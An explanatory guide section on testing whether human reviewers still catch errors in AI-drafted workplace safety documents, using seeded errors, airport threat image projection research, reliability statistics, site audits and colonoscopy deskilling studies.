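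Asking reviewers how well they are doing isn't enough to show whether review still works. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people used a new display of each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions to check AI agents' work. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports have the same problem, since a baggage screener who finds no bombs all year could be excellent or inattentive. Many use threat image projection software, which inserts an X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later screener performance improves*, trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

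*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the feedback screeners receive. A message tells the screener when they have found an inserted image, missed one, or flagged something the system didn't insert. After finding an inserted image, the screener has to check the bag again without it.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million inserted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through security. Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests. Scoring one standard deviation higher on finding inserted images went with about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% pass rate to roughly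 85%.

But screeners scored higher on inserted images than on covert tests, so a screener who finds 90% of the images will probably find a smaller share of real weapons. One reason may be that some of the images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images. Judging by their ratings, 34% of the airport's images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

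Average scores at the airport in Buser's study also rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved or may have come to recognise the test images, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

The results are useful only if they reach someone who can act on them. The US government's audit office, GAO, reported in 2016 that airports had not been sending all their results to the national database, which limited what the security agency could learn from them for training.

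### Choosing seeded errors and keeping them off the site

A seeded error is a mistake that someone deliberately puts in a draft to measure whether reviewers find it, then removes before the draft is used. The best seeded errors are based on mistakes the AI has actually made, especially ones an earlier reviewer missed. Absurd errors make reviewers look better than they are because they are easy to spot.

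| Kind of error | Example in a draft for cleaning a chemical tank | What a reviewer has to do to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Delete the rescue plan | Ask how anyone would get an unconscious worker out |
| False statement | Change an exposure limit from 50 to 500 parts per million | Open the data sheet |
| Foreign rule | Replace the local regulation with another country's | Check which law applies |
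| Conflict with the site | Isolate a valve that the plant removed last year | Visit the tank or ask the crew |
| Missed combination | Keep the solvent and the electric heater but delete the fire warning | Consider the two together |

A large share of the errors a firm plants to test its review should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were pieces of information Litvak had deleted. A firm that plants only wrong numbers may therefore overestimate how well its review works.

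Seeded errors are safest in copies of drafts for finished jobs, because no crew will work from them. The firm can mix these copies into the normal queue, with the photographs and crew notes from the day. Reviewers can't visit the site as it was, so this tests every part of the review except the site visit.

Seeding a live draft with errors is riskier. Someone other than the reviewer should keep a list of the seeded errors. The software should block the draft's release until that person has removed them all and the reviewer has checked the clean version. A firm that can't guarantee this should seed only old drafts. Reviewers should know that seeded errors exist, as the airport screeners did, but not which drafts contain them.

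Reviewers will also flag problems that nobody planted. Buser and colleagues cite a warning that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system reports no inserted image. A reviewer could likewise dismiss a flagged problem after learning that it wasn't planted, so every such problem needs to be followed up as possibly real.

### Scoring the results

If reviewers find 30 of 40 seeded errors, their score is 75%. With so few errors, the true rate could be quite different. A standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is:

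(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the score, n is the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96. If reviewers find 30 of 40 errors, the interval runs from about 60% to 86%. If they find only 24 of 40 the next time, the 15-point fall could still be due to chance. With 160 errors in each round, a fall of that size would be fairly clear evidence of a decline.

The total can also hide large differences between types of error. A score of 30 out of 40 could mean that reviewers caught 19 of 20 false statements (95%) but only 11 of 20 omissions (55%). Errors that could kill someone need their own score too. Recording when in a session each miss happened is also useful, because detection may decline over time. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) reports one study of inserted images in which detection fell after ten minutes when screeners' workload was high.

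Scores for individual reviewers need far more data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was luck. They consider 0.7 enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the person. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test k times as long:

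new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Starting from r = 0.7, reaching 0.9 takes a test about 3.9 times as long, or nearly 400 images.

A contractor can't collect that many. The contractor with 60 drafts a week and five reviewers carries out 90 checks a week, or 18 per reviewer. If one draft in 20 contained a seeded error, each reviewer would see about 0.9 a week and take more than two years to reach 100. Seeded errors are therefore a better test of a small firm's whole procedure than of any one reviewer, and a poor basis for disciplining reviewers.

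*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies that develop AI test their whole procedure in a similar way, by measuring the share of seeded flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the people. A firm with several layers of review can record where each error was found, but what matters to the crew is how many errors get past every layer.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

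Two people who check the same drafts independently can provide an estimate without any seeded errors, using the same formula as for the two hazard lists. Suppose one reviewer finds 24 errors, the other finds 20, and 16 are on both lists. Together they have found 24 + 20 − 16 = 28. The second reviewer found 16 of the first reviewer's 24, or two-thirds. If she finds two-thirds of all errors, then her 20 are two-thirds of the total:

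estimated total = 24 × 20 / 16 = 30

That leaves about two errors that neither has found. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With 14 shared errors instead of 16, the total would be about 34, with four left to find.

The estimate is too low when the reviewers tend to find the same errors, as it was for the hazard lists. Suppose the drafts contain 40 errors, 20 easy and 20 hard. The first reviewer finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and the second finds 80% and 20%. They would again find 24 and 20, with about 16 in common, because both lists consist mostly of easy errors. The formula would still give 30, but 12 errors would remain instead of two. The firm should treat the result as a minimum, unless the reviewers' expertise differs so much that they rarely find the same errors, in which case it may be too high.

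Seeded errors offer another estimate of how many real errors remain. If reviewers find 75% of the seeded errors and 12 real ones in the same drafts, there were probably about 12 / 0.75 = 16 real errors, so about four remain. The score's interval of 60% to 86% gives a range of two to eight. This estimate is also too low if the seeded errors are easier to find than the real ones, as the inserted images at the airport seem to have been.

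### Repeat audits on site

A site audit is the closest thing to a covert test. Someone who took no part in the review goes to the site while the work is under way, lists the hazards and controls they can see, and only then reads the approved document. This can reveal errors that nobody thought to seed, and controls that are in the document but not in place on site.

The firm should pick the jobs to audit at random, with extra visits to the most dangerous ones, because auditors who choose for themselves may pick sites that are tidy or close to the office. It should repeat the audits every month or quarter. If 3 of 60 audited jobs have a serious hazard missing from the approved document, the observed rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 14%. Even if no audited job has one missing, the true rate could be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three.

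*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests records for AI companies to keep that would make later audits easier. For each AI output, the company would note whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, and what defects were found afterwards. It would also report how serious the defects were and how long they took to find. On a building site, a hazard missing from the AI's advice is much more worrying if it is discovered after six months than if the crew spots it on the first morning.

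### Near-miss reports

A near-miss form should record whether AI helped write the advice for the job and, if so, which version. The investigator can then compare the AI's draft, the approved document and what happened.

| What the comparison shows | What to look at |
|---|---|
| The hazard is in neither the draft nor the approved document | The AI tool and the reviewers' search for missing hazards |
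| The hazard is in the draft, but a reviewer deleted it | The evidence that reviewers need for a deletion |
| The advice was right until the site changed | The conditions that end an approval |
| The advice was right, but the crew did something else | Supervision, or whether the control was practicable |

These reports should be compared with the amount of work done. If a firm uses AI drafts for 75% of its jobs and all the jobs are equally risky, one would expect six of every eight near misses to happen on jobs with AI drafts. A fall in reports is as ambiguous as a fall in corrections, since people may have stopped reporting.

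HSE plans to consult in 2026/27 on possible changes to Britain's injury reporting regulations and on what people want from a digital reporting service. The plan doesn't mention a question about AI use, but the consultation would be a good opportunity to suggest one.

### Retesting after an update or a new kind of work

A model update can perform better on average and still miss hazards that the old version caught. Suppose a firm runs the old and new versions on the same 60 past jobs. The old version misses a serious hazard in six jobs and the new one in four, but only one job is in both groups. The update therefore fixed five failures and introduced three. The overall improvement could be due to chance, and the new failures may be harder to catch because reviewers have learned to look for the old ones. The firm should show reviewers the new failures before they review any live drafts from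 the new version.

A workplace should also test its reviewers with the new drafts. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a study with 462 participants and reports the researchers' recommendation to measure people and AI together on a range of challenging cases. A supplier may change a model without telling its customers, so running a few of the test jobs every month is a sensible precaution.

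Good scores on trench work are weak evidence that review will work for demolition. When a firm starts a new kind of work, it should treat each job as unusual, and so assign the extra reviewer, until it has enough results from that kind of work. In the meantime, retired employees may be able to describe past jobs to use as test cases.

### Do people lose skill when they rely on AI?

Reviewers who have stopped looking for hazards can start again, but they may still miss hazards if they have lost the skill to find them. The best-known evidence of such skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel.

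In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They used it for only some patients. Budzyń and colleagues looked at the colonoscopies done without AI, comparing those from the three months before the system was introduced with those from the three months after. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises the results for the 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

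| Examinations without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Average number of adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Average number of advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with over 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months. The study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can affect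 how much they find.

The patients also differed, but one of the differences makes the fall in the detection rate harder to explain. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the rate because the doctors found adenomas more often in men.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* objects that the other two measures did not fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had lost skill. The objection is fair for advanced adenomas, which did not change. But the average number of adenomas fell by 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate. Although that fall could be due to chance, it is hardly evidence that skill stayed the same.

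A Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between the doctors, neither group's rate had changed significantly between the first and last phases.

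Both studies may be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial also couldn't rule out a modest loss, since its interval for the experienced doctors includes a final rate of about 23%. A safety reviewer who uses AI on most days and occasionally works without it is more like the Polish doctors.

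Research on this in safety work has only started. HSE is studying reliance on AI in high-hazard industries through a project called ThinkSHARP. In March, HSE (2026) invited engineers and safety professionals to volunteer for interviews and to complete a ten-minute survey on how they use AI, which closed on 17 April. HSE does not appear to have published results yet. The survey could show how much people rely on AI, but measuring a loss of skill would require testing them without it.

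### Keeping reviewers' skills

In their letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose regular practice with the AI turned off and separate audits of performance with and without it. They argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, and that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials of the effect and of ways to reduce it.

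| Countermeasure | How a safety firm could use it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Practice without AI | Each reviewer writes one full risk assessment a month unaided | A proposal, which the letter did not test |
| Separate scores with and without AI | Use seeded drafts for one score and unaided hazard lists for the other | Would detect a loss, but would not prevent it |
| Thinking before asking the AI | Save a hazard list before opening the draft | Indirect support from a puzzle experiment |
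| Feedback on reliance | Tell reviewers how often they accept a draft without adding anything | An experiment found less reliance on AI |

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse after losing access to it. Their later skill was more closely related to how much they had reasoned independently while they had the AI than to how often they had asked for help. The researchers did not assign people to reason independently, so those who did may have been better at puzzles anyway.

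*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested changes to the AI assistant itself. Feedback that made people think about their own use of the assistant led them to hand less work over to it. That is encouraging, but handing over less work does not guarantee that people keep a skill, and neither experiment involved safety reviewers.

If reviewers save their own hazard list before opening each AI draft, the firm has a record of their unaided work. Every few months, it can check what share of the serious hazards in the final documents appeared on those lists. A falling share could mean that reviewers are losing skill or that they have started leaving the obvious hazards to the AI. Giving them a few jobs that they know will have no AI draft would help show which.
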